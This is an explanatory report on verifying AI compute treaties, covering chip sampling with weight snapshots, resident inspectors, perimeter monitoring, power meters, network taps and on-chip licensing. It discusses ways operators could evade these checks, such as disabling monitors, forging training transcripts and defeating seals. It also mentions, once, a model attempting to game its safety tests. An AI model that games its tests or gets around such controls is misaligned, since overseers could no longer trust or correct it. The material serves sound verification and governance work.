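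The inspections would be one part of a much larger system. Auditors would rely on logs that reveal any alteration and on cryptographic records of where models came from. They would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and several teams would work independently so that no single team could hide a violation. Whistleblowers would receive rewards for disclosing the company's unreported computing. Together, these measures should allow auditors to detect even relatively small hidden training runs, though they might miss a completely new method of evasion.

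Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". In January 2026 they thought the fourth level might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called this uncertain. Their judgment covers each level as a whole, so governments could allow unannounced visits sooner, but inspectors would then lack the records that the fourth level depends on.

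### What surprise can and cannot add

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's management and security once or twice a year, add reviews when it trains or releases a model, and automatically monitor whatever changes fastest. By the same logic, inspectors could count chips on occasional visits, but they would need continuous measurements to know what the chips were computing.

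Unannounced visits would still be valuable for violations that last for weeks. An operator who disabled a monitoring device for six weeks would probably escape a yearly audit, but with random monthly visits there would be a 75% chance that one began while the device was off. The operator could not restore it in time if the repair took longer than the inspectors' walk from the gate to the server room. Surprise visits would thus help protect the equipment that monitors the chips between inspections. Baker and colleagues recommend cameras partly for the same purpose.

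Inspectors on an unannounced visit cannot recover a finished training run if the operator has deleted its files. With records the operator cannot alter, such as weight snapshots, they could detect even a 2.8-hour run weeks later.

If records were reliable, the operator could not destroy the evidence before a scheduled visit, so secrecy about the date would matter less. The main concern would be how long a prohibited model might be in use before anyone read the records. With visits every 30 days, that delay could not exceed 30 days. With random visits at the same average rate, it would average 30 days and exceed 90 days in about one case in twenty. A guaranteed maximum gap between visits would therefore be more useful than surprise, as long as the records lasted longer than the gap.

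## Random sampling of chips and their records

Inspectors could detect a prohibited training run after it ends if the chips that took part still hold evidence of it. Shavit describes how chips could keep that evidence and how inspectors could find it by examining a small random sample of the chips.

### From a chip's log to a training run

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds part of the weights, usually millions or billions of numbers. These numbers depend on the training data, its order, the settings and the random starting values. Two different runs would practically never produce the same numbers, so the weights on one chip can identify the run.

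In this system, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments and saves a copy of the chip's part of the weights, called a weight snapshot, to the operator's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the copy. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors can read the hash without learning the weights, which are a trade secret. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew them in advance could prepare for them. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would give inspectors more evidence, but a whole training run may have to pause while a single chip takes one.

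Inspectors can learn very little from a snapshot alone, so the operator must also keep a transcript of each training run. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from different stages of the run. Small runs need transcripts too, because inspectors cannot tell from one part of a model how much training the model has had. The operator first gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which keep its contents private but prevent anyone from rewriting it later.

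Inspectors then draw chips at random from a list of all the chips the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data center, or, to keep inspectors out of the building, the operator can remove the servers' storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral site. For every hash the inspectors find, the operator has to produce a training transcript that accounts for it. Inspectors test the transcript by rerunning short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust. If it passes, they can calculate the run's total FLOP and compare it with the limit. A hash that no transcript accounts for would lead to an investigation.

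Inspectors would draw their sample from an international directory of chips. Efficient AI training requires chips made at the 14-nanometer scale or finer, which fewer than two dozen factories could produce in 2023. Monitors would count the chips these factories make, follow each one to its owner and enter it in the directory. Owners would have to report sales and losses.

### How many chips inspectors would examine

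One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run that used thousands. Suppose that k of N chips took part in a violation and that each of them holds a snapshot from it. A random draw misses them with probability 1 − k/N, so n draws all miss them with a probability of about:

(1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 10,000 of a million chips took part in a violation, each random draw has a 99% chance of picking a chip that didn't. Inspectors would need about 299 draws for a 95% chance of detecting the violation. If only 1,000 chips took part, they would need about 2,995. The number of draws depends on the share of chips involved, so 299 would also be enough if 100,000 of ten million chips took part.

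Shavit's formula allows for chips that took part but happened not to save a snapshot. To detect a run with probability p, inspectors must examine at least s chips in each monitoring period:

s = (Tₘ ÷ T) × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q), where q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- H is the training threshold in FLOP.
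- T is the number of days the operator takes to perform H FLOP.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days. Inspectors draw one sample per period.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- q is the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part and holds a snapshot.

Performing H FLOP in T days takes at least H ÷ (aT) chips, so H ÷ (aTC) corresponds to k/N in the simple case. The other factor in q is the chance that a participating chip saves at least one snapshot during a monitoring period, which is 95% for 30-day periods and a snapshot every ten days. Inspectors get several chances to detect a run that lasts several periods, so the ratio Tₘ ÷ T makes the sample smaller for such runs.

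A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run does not show a violation, because the operator could have stopped at the limit. The formula therefore applies to runs of at least 2H, where any snapshot from the second half is evidence of a violation. To detect smaller violations, inspectors can set H to half the real limit.

The next table gives some of Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would examine per year. These estimates assume a 90% chance of detection, chips about as fast as an H100, a snapshot every ten days, and 30 days for both T and Tₘ.

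| Threshold in FLOP | Comparable model | Operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Projected | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Projected | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors would examine about a quarter of an operator's chips every year at the GPT-3 level and less than 1% at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

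A government could combine chips from several companies, so Shavit proposes that international inspectors treat all the world's chips as one pool. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. On the same assumptions, checking for compliance with the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the book treaty and the MIRI agreement would take about 2.3 million checks a year and 2,300 inspectors.

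These estimates assume that chips train at their full theoretical speed. At half that speed, an operator would need twice as many chips and inspectors would need to examine only about half as many, but training in the faster 8-bit format would cancel this advantage.

### Which sites inspectors would visit

The draw would also determine where inspectors go. With 299 draws from a million chips, a site that holds 10,000 has a 95% chance of being drawn at least once. The chance is 26% for a site with 1,000 chips and 3% for one with 100. If inspectors drew a new sample every month, they would visit the largest of these sites almost every month and the smallest about once every three years. Larger sites would get more visits without any negotiation over size bands. If both sides watched the draw, a government would also find it hard to accuse inspectors of singling out its sites.

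The drawback is that inspectors would have to visit many sites. If each of 200 sites held 5,000 of the million chips, one round of sampling would take inspectors to about 155 sites. Shipping the selected servers to a neutral site would avoid some of these trips, but the operator could not use the servers in the meantime.

### Detecting short runs

Monthly random visits have only a 0.4% chance of coinciding with a 2.8-hour run. With snapshots, finishing quickly does not help the operator, because using twice as many chips for half as long leaves the expected number of snapshots the same.

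Suppose that 100,000 H100s keep training for 2.8 hours after passing the limit, long enough for another 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days, about 1,160 of them would save one in that time. Inspectors who came weeks later would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots by examining about 260 of the site's chips. If the operator spread the same work over 30 days, it would need only 390 chips, about 370 of which would save a snapshot. Inspectors would then have to examine about 810 chips for the same chance.

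Shavit proves that an operator can never lower the chance of detection by using more chips for less time. Using fewer chips for longer helps the operator very little, because inspectors draw more samples before the run ends. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

### How long the records must last

The hash stays on the chip after training ends, so inspectors can find it weeks later. They also need the transcript to tell what kind of run the hash came from.

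If a run ends the day after a visit, operators have to keep its records until inspectors return and finish their checks. The longest safe interval between visits is therefore the retention time minus the time an inspection takes. If operators must keep records for 90 days and an inspection takes 10 days, inspectors have to return at least every 80 days. Keeping the hashes for a year would not lengthen the interval if operators could still delete the transcripts after 90 days.

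Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to stop a run before it passes the limit could set H to a fraction of the real limit and draw samples continuously. But setting H to a tenth of the limit requires about ten times as many checks.

None of the studies recommends a specific retention time. Shavit would have operators keep transcripts until inspectors have examined them, although a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system based on records of a data center's network traffic. Operators would store the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as they want to be able to prove compliance.

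Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data, such as users' prompts, for a much shorter period, "perhaps days", because stored data can leak. If the same period applied to training transcripts, inspectors would have to return every few days, which for a large site is close to a permanent presence. Cost is not a strong reason to delete prompts so soon, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them for a month adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing them with a large model. Storing them for a full year would add well under 1%.

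Keeping records for a long time would also help answer questions that come up between visits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using verifiable records of a data center's activity to check claims about past incidents, such as a model's attempt to game its safety tests.

### Why the sample has to grow

Faster chips make violations harder to find because an operator needs fewer chips for the same run. Better algorithms have a similar effect if the agreement lowers its limit in response, because a run at the new limit also takes fewer chips.

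In the simple case with a million chips, suppose chips and algorithms each become three times as efficient. The violation that took 10,000 chips then takes about 1,100, so inspectors have to examine about 2,700 chips instead of 299. If the total number of chips also doubles, inspectors have to examine about 5,400.

Shavit expects inspectors to keep detecting the largest runs with few samples, because those runs use a large share of the available chips. This would help an agreement that covers only the most advanced models of the day. The book treaty and the MIRI agreement instead aim to stop AI from passing a certain level of ability, so their inspectors would have to examine more and more chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could enforce such a limit indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most capable systems while countries prepare defenses.

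### Whether the firmware is trustworthy

Inspectors have to be sure that every monitored chip ran the logging firmware the whole time and that nobody altered the hashes. Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage this usually leaves.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust". Individual researchers on small budgets had broken the hardware security of leading companies several times, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought that the H100's safeguard against returning to older firmware was probably too weak for this purpose. Shavit's scheme had no working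 prototype in April 2026, and Ansari's judgment that proof of training still needs research applies to it too.

Even secure firmware would need a way to identify which data to save. Programs store a model's weights in different areas of memory, and AI chips also run software without weights, such as climate models. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such software from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone develops a method. A sample with no violations would therefore clear only the chips that the operator had agreed to have monitored.

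Cankaya and colleagues propose keeping records with equipment at the edge of a data center instead of relying on the AI chips. The equipment computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors later ask for the data behind a random selection of them. As with chips, if an operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The equipment still needs testing, and it would record what passes in and out of the building instead of what each chip computes.

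### Whether the inventory is complete

Because a sample cannot include unregistered chips, the directory has to be complete. This looks achievable for new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in under a year, and Ansari thinks one would require engineering work but no fundamental research. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, then send inspectors to look for the chips. Governments could also pay owners to move their chips to central sites, and buy broken ones so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

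### Whether inspectors can check the training records

Researchers have made the most progress on getting computers to repeat a calculation exactly. In 2023, Shavit expected two runs of the same training program to diverge because of small hardware variations. Inspectors would then have to accept an approximate match, which would make it easier for a false transcript to pass.

This is still a common problem. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs with identical settings can produce meaningfully different models. But DeepSeek has solved it for DeepSeek-V4, a large model it described in April 2026, whose training system gives exactly the same result every time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a similar success with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and calls exact repetition a "tractable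 engineering problem".

Exact repetition often depends on using the same equipment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that running finished models gave identical results as long as the chip model, the software, the number format and the way the model was divided among chips stayed the same. Inspectors might therefore need trusted computers with every type of chip that operators use. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports exact matches across three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for one part of the calculation used to run a finished model.

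Even a perfect match does not prove that a transcript is genuine, because the operator could have constructed it afterwards to hide a different run. Shavit left open the problem of ruling this out. Baker and colleagues list further checks that could help. For example, operators might have to start from random weights and put the training data in a random order, and inspectors could test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data used just before it. Researchers have tried these checks in only a few experiments, and a random order does not work when a model generates its own training data during the run.

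Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that operators could begin keeping transcripts within a year, but that developing a way to check them through partial reruns would take one to five years. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could securely store their programs until better methods of checking them exist. An operator considering a violation would then risk being caught by future methods as well as current ones.

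## Inspectors stationed permanently at data centers

Without chip records that both sides trust, inspectors have to monitor a site while its chips are running. Visits alone would rarely be enough at the largest sites, which could finish a prohibited training run in under three hours. The book treaty and the MIRI agreement therefore require continuous monitoring of every declared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, though neither draft requires a resident inspector at every one.

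### What continuous verification requires

The rule is in Article VII of both drafts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the annotated text of the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists in-person inspectors there as one of six possible methods and lets the agency's technical secretariat add others.

Under Article VII, the secretariat could, for example, rely on cameras and a power meter at a university with 24 H100s and station a team of inspectors at a campus with 100,000 chips.

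Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors "ongoing physical access to chips" and reduce inspections as better monitoring devices become available. They think owners could probably bypass any remote monitoring that current technology allows. Until that changes, they see continuous on-site monitoring and switching the chips off as the only realistic options.

Ongoing access is weaker than permanent presence, because inspectors who can enter whenever they like might choose to come only twice a week.

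Neither draft lists duties for inspectors who stay permanently. Their main advantage would be that they could check equipment without giving the operator notice. If a camera failed or the power reading jumped, even at night, an inspector could reach the server room within minutes, before the operator had time to repair a disabled device or remove a fast cable. Permanent inspectors could also watch repairs, which give technicians a legitimate reason to open servers and unplug monitoring equipment. But without job lists, network measurements or some other source of information about what the chips are computing, they would mostly be guarding hardware.

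Permanent presence is more practical at a few large sites than at many small ones, since keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. Article V of both drafts partly addresses this by barring states from spreading their chips over too many places to monitor and by letting the technical body order further consolidation. A thousand rooms with 24 H100s each hold only 24,000 chips, which would fit in one large data center. The owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

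### Who inspects and who approves

Under Article III of the book treaty, the International Superintelligence Agency would do the verification. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on its 15-member council, but no veto. If the council could not agree within 24 hours on a change to the verification methods, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough to station inspectors at American or Chinese data centers over both governments' objections.

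In the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would each verify compliance for themselves, with the Coalition Technical Body coordinating. Scher and colleagues prefer this arrangement because each country could satisfy itself that the other was complying while giving up as little autonomy as possible. The commentary to the book treaty acknowledges that a central agency requires more trust, since states might doubt its independence from its most powerful members.

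The difference matters most for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which both drafts allow under supervision.

| | Book treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a run | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve; the technical body can also refuse |
| Where they decide | Anywhere | Inspectors must be at the training facility |
| If nobody replies | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | The run may not start |
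| Who learns about the run | The agency, and other members only if it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who can grant exceptions | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

Under the book treaty, the state submits the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse the run if it does not get enough access. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may begin. The agency can extend the review any number of times by giving notice, although the state may appeal to the agency's head or the council against excessive delay. The 30-day rule therefore protects developers much less against repeated extensions than against a failure to respond. The drafters describe the system in their commentary as "reporting but not approval",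 which understates the agency's power.

The MIRI agreement requires written approval from inspectors for a run. Before giving it, they must confirm that the code uses only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. They could read the code and data there or through a secure system that the technical body has approved, but they would have to be at the facility to approve the run.

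Neither draft requires inspectors to stay once training begins. In both, the technical body may monitor the run, ask for copies of the model at different stages and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It also approves small changes in advance, which the developer can make during training if it reports them. A laboratory that trained two mid-sized models a year could therefore comply with the MIRI agreement by receiving inspectors before each run, with equipment monitoring the chips between visits.

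If reports arrived faster than inspectors could read them, the book treaty would let unreviewed runs go ahead after 30 days unless the agency asked for more time. The MIRI agreement would make unreviewed runs wait, including harmless ones. Its rule is better at stopping a dangerous run, but either government could also use it to halt the other's mid-sized training runs by not sending an inspector. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and does not require them to give reasons.

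The rule also applies to clusters too small to declare, because even 16 H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. An owner who wanted to train beyond that level would have to report the run and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to arrive where the chips are. If the owner did not report it, inspectors would be unlikely to find out.

In most countries, both inspectors would be foreign. A developer in Brazil would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, and a Brazilian inspector's approval would not count. One of an American developer's two approvals would come from its own government, so the Chinese approval would probably be harder to get. The MIRI agreement allows more countries to join the executive council and gain a veto over the technical body, but Article IV would still require approval only from American and Chinese inspectors.

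Taiwan would be an especially difficult case. It makes most of the world's AI chips, and the drafters hope it would treat itself as bound by the agreement, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, and the book treaty's agency could seek similar access. But under the MIRI agreement, inspectors representing Beijing would have to approve mid-sized training runs in Taiwan in person, which has no precedent in the nuclear arrangement.

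Scher and colleagues have revised their paper, but the latest version still requires approval from both countries' inspectors. The main relevant change is that the commentary no longer contains the phrase "reporting but not approval", which an earlier version had kept from the book treaty. The phrase contradicted the article itself, which required written approval, and a government could have exploited the contradiction in a dispute. The commentary on monitoring chips at the site or switching them off is the same in both versions.

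### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify

Under Article VII of both drafts, owners must switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot adequately verify, even without proof of a violation. Inspectors or approved equipment must then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

This gives hosts a strong reason to cooperate. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million, and the book treaty's drafters note that AI chips typically last only a few years. An owner who kept inspectors out for a year could lose a large part of that investment.

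Article VII does not define how much assurance is enough, so officials could misuse the rule to shut down a rival's data centers. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could protect themselves with their vetoes, but either could also use its veto to avoid having to switch off chips. Countries outside the executive council would have no veto.

Checking idle chips is easier than checking active ones because any use is a violation. Inspectors mainly need to know whether the chips are drawing power, and do not have to distinguish permitted programs from forbidden ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. If the owner disconnects the chips' power line, the reading on that line should fall to zero. Inspectors could seal the switch and point a camera at it, without seeing any code, customer data or models.

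They could also detect very small violations this way. Ten of the 10,000 chips would draw only 7 kilowatts. Inspectors could easily miss that among the normal fluctuations of a working data center, but it would be obvious on a line that should carry no current.

If chips are left on instead of shut off, inspectors have to worry about what existing models are doing as well as about training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025, they did not think existing models could obviously contribute much to that research. Models have improved considerably since then, so inspectors would now have more reason to check what the models are being used for.

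An owner could remove idle chips and use them elsewhere while the power reading stayed at zero, so inspectors would also have to count the chips and seal the racks or keep them on camera. A government that decided to abandon the agreement could reconnect the power. Inspectors would probably notice immediately but could not stop it.

Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic alternative of eliminating existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to create superintelligence, which would give others much more time to intervene. They rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use.

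Article VII also lets the technical body restrict chips instead of switching them off. It can limit how fast chips communicate with each other, calculate, or use memory, and which number formats they use. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections outside the group. These chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they could not be efficiently combined with other groups for a training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to read any code.

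Such limits could reduce the need for permanent inspectors. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 91 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could visit several times during a run. The limits would help less with further training of existing models, because the same group could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about nine days. Someone would also have to ensure that the owner did not reconnect the groups between visits.

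### Perimeter and portal monitoring

Inspectors could also be permanently stationed outside a data center. In perimeter and portal monitoring, they watch the site's boundary and check what passes through its gates. Scher and Thiergart would use cameras in a similar way, to make sure that no chips leave.

This approach works best for keeping an inventory. Suppose inspectors have counted 20,000 chips inside a building. If they search everything that enters or leaves, they can keep the count up to date without going back into the server rooms. They would first have to search the whole building, because chips hidden there before the count would never pass the gate. At the gate, they would have to search even bags and boxes of spare parts, since someone could use one to carry out an AI chip, whereas guards at a missile factory can ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile.

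Inspectors at the boundary can learn much less about what the chips are doing. According to both treaty texts, power use, heat and network traffic should provide "some clues". For example, if an operator claims that a site is answering customers' questions, the site should exchange data with the outside world all day. If its chips ran at full power but little data went in or out, inspectors would have a reason to ask what the chips were doing. But an operator who expected this check could generate meaningless traffic.

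Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably find it difficult to identify programs from outside measurements, such as power use, if a government was trying to deceive them. It might become feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code, because they could then record the measurements that known programs produce at that site and compare later readings with them. But the operator would have to reveal some of its code, giving up part of the privacy that makes perimeter monitoring attractive.

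Inspectors at the gate would also struggle to stop someone from taking a finished model out of the data center. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The operator could instead encrypt the model and send it over the network, and inspectors would see only that it had sent a large file.

Network monitoring at a data center's boundary would be more useful against training runs that several sites carry out together than against a run at a single large site, which could train a model without sending anything out. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips at different sites might be able to combine for a large run. The sites would have to keep exchanging data during training, so inspectors could look for this traffic or limit the capacity of the lines.

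Perimeter and portal monitoring would suit a site where the chips are switched off. Inspectors could measure the power supply from outside and check that nobody carried chips through the gates. At an active site, they would need another way to find out what the chips were computing.

### Precedents for permanent inspectors

The drafters cite several existing inspection systems to show that permanent monitoring is practical. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that countries can implement a measure, but not that it will work for AI.

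The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, which suggests that a private company can run a complex, security-sensitive business with government inspectors permanently on site. But two people working 40 hours a week can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours, so an inspector is not always present. The inspectors also work for the plant's own government and mainly check safety, and the owner has its own reasons to avoid an accident. Foreign inspectors at a data center might have to detect a violation that the host government had ordered, and the nuclear example offers little evidence about how well they would do that.

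American slaughterhouses are closer to the MIRI agreement's approval rule. They may not slaughter animals unless inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, are present. Data centers could similarly be allowed to train models, or even to do any computing, only while inspectors were there. The company would then have a reason to let them in. However, data center inspectors would need instruments or records to see what the chips were doing, while meat inspectors can examine the animals and carcasses directly. The meat inspection service also has no interest in closing slaughterhouses down, whereas the United States and China might each benefit if their inspectors delayed the other country's work.

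Monitoring under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most relevant political precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it while they were rivals. The treaty banned most of their missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. According to the book treaty's commentary, it allowed inspections for 13 years at designated sites that had once produced such missiles. Inspectors could continuously monitor a site's boundary and gates, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. They could not enter the vehicles or the sites.

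A similar system could help track chips at a data center, especially if the host refused to let foreigners into the server rooms. But the INF inspectors were looking for a large object that the treaty banned, whereas AI chips would be legal and a violation could consist only of running a prohibited program on them. The drafters acknowledge this limitation and say that reliable checks on chip use would probably need a combination of methods, such as cameras, devices on the chips and inspectors inside the data center.

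They also cite the IAEA, which does much of its continuous monitoring with equipment. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. That averages about two cameras and 33 seals for each of the roughly 700 facilities it monitors. This is good evidence that an international agency can monitor many sites without stationing people at all of them. At data centers, cameras and seals could show inspectors that nobody had removed a chip or changed a cable. They would be much less useful for checking what the chips computed.

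The drafters cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent for sharing data. Under the treaty, each side gave the other almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment and formatting information needed to read it. Data center operators could similarly provide records of chip activity, and the drafters note that cloud companies already collect some information about their customers' computing. Inspectors would still have to make sure that operators had not altered or left out any records.

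## Equipment that could reduce the need for inspectors

Sensors, recording devices and security features on the chips could help inspectors find out what a site is computing, and might let them visit less often. How much less often depends on the device, because people still have to install it, protect it from tampering and respond to its alarms.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips, which they call layers. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so a country trying to cheat would have to get past all six. The last column of the table is based on how each layer works.

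| Layer | How it would work | Physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Owners may have to replace insecure chips; inspectors then look for tampering |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Server rooms, to install and guard the taps |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors help estimate total computing, and secure computers rerun part of the declared work | Server rooms for the sensors, and a separate guarded cluster for the reruns |
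| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | None |
| Interviews | Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to staff, at the site or elsewhere |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | None that the host has to grant |

The layers that need the most access are the least ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, though the amount depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They expect states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

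They also designed the layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level that the book treaty and the MIRI agreement ban. Equipment that reliably detected such a run could still miss a smaller one that both drafts ban.

### Cameras and seals

If inspectors used cameras and seals as nuclear inspectors do, they would first count every chip, then seal the servers and point cameras at the aisles and exits. On later visits they could check the seals instead of counting everything again, but they would still have to fit new seals after repairs and service the cameras.

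Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers wants to disconnect 1,000 chips from their monitoring devices. Workers would have to open 125 servers, or one in ten. Inspectors who checked the seals on 29 randomly chosen servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal. Two people could probably do that in a morning, so a visit every few months might be enough to find out that someone had opened the servers, though not what the chips had done since.

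The calculation assumes that nobody can open and reclose a seal without leaving a mark. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras will provide full assurance against a capable government in the near future, if ever. A government could practice on a replica in secret until its method worked. Cankaya therefore wants cameras, sensors or vetted guards to watch the verification equipment for as long as it is in use.

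### Power meters and network taps

A meter on a building's supply line measures how much electricity the site uses, which gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. Inspectors would have to install the meter, calibrate it and occasionally look for hidden supply lines or generators. Between those visits, they could read the meter remotely.

Such a meter is too coarse to reveal a modest training run at a large site. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. The chips at a site with 100,000 H100s can draw 70 megawatts, and a run like BLOOM's would make up about 0.2% of that.

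Measurements taken closer to the chips provide more information. According to Ansari, software that combined data on power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators were not trying to hide anything, and nobody had systematically tested how well the method works when operators do try.

Network taps would give inspectors much more detail, because they copy the data going into and out of the servers. In Cankaya's system, the inspecting country samples hashes of this data, much as in Cankaya and colleagues' scheme for traffic at a data center's edge. The operator must then feed the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers rerun the work and release an answer in a form both sides agreed on, such as whether the model was on a list of permitted ones.

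Cankaya wants to automate this process as far as possible, since it would have to screen millions of jobs a day. People or sensors would continuously watch four things:

- who enters the building, and which devices they touch
- whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals, which could carry data out
- the cables of the taps and other sensors
- the outer perimeter

Inspectors would check other things only occasionally and at random, including the seals, the sensors' behavior and who manufactured each device, but the site would need constant guarding. Even after an inspection, neither country would trust a chip it had not made itself.

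### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

Inspectors who rerun declared jobs also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Let C be the most computing a site could do in a given period, V the computing that went into verified jobs, and I the capacity that sensors show was idle. The unexplained remainder is:

U = C − V − I

If U is smaller than the training threshold, the site cannot have carried out a prohibited run by itself in that period.

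This is a demanding standard at a large site. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 28 hours, or 3.9% of a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's capacity. With 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99.6%.

They would also need to know how long each declared job should have taken. An operator could claim that a job took ten hours when an efficient version needs nine, and use the spare hour for something else. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem to estimate the best achievable efficiency for a given program and cluster, and the power the chips should draw.

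Much of the inspectors' work would move from the data center to the computers that do the reruns, which both sides would have to guard. Inspectors could check samples there every day without visiting the data center. They would still have to visit it to maintain the sensors used to estimate C and I, and to make sure that the accounts included every chip.

### Mechanisms on the chip

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could help establish where a chip is. Servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometers of the server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from another machine, so inspectors would have to examine some chips for tampering. If the keys were secure, inspectors could make far fewer trips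 to count chips.

Other mechanisms would limit or record what a chip computes. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which each chip has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops unless it receives a new license. Up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would each enforce this, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An uncooperative owner's licenses would run out, so inspectors would not have to switch off the chips in person. But owners would need new chips, as they might for Shavit's weight snapshots.

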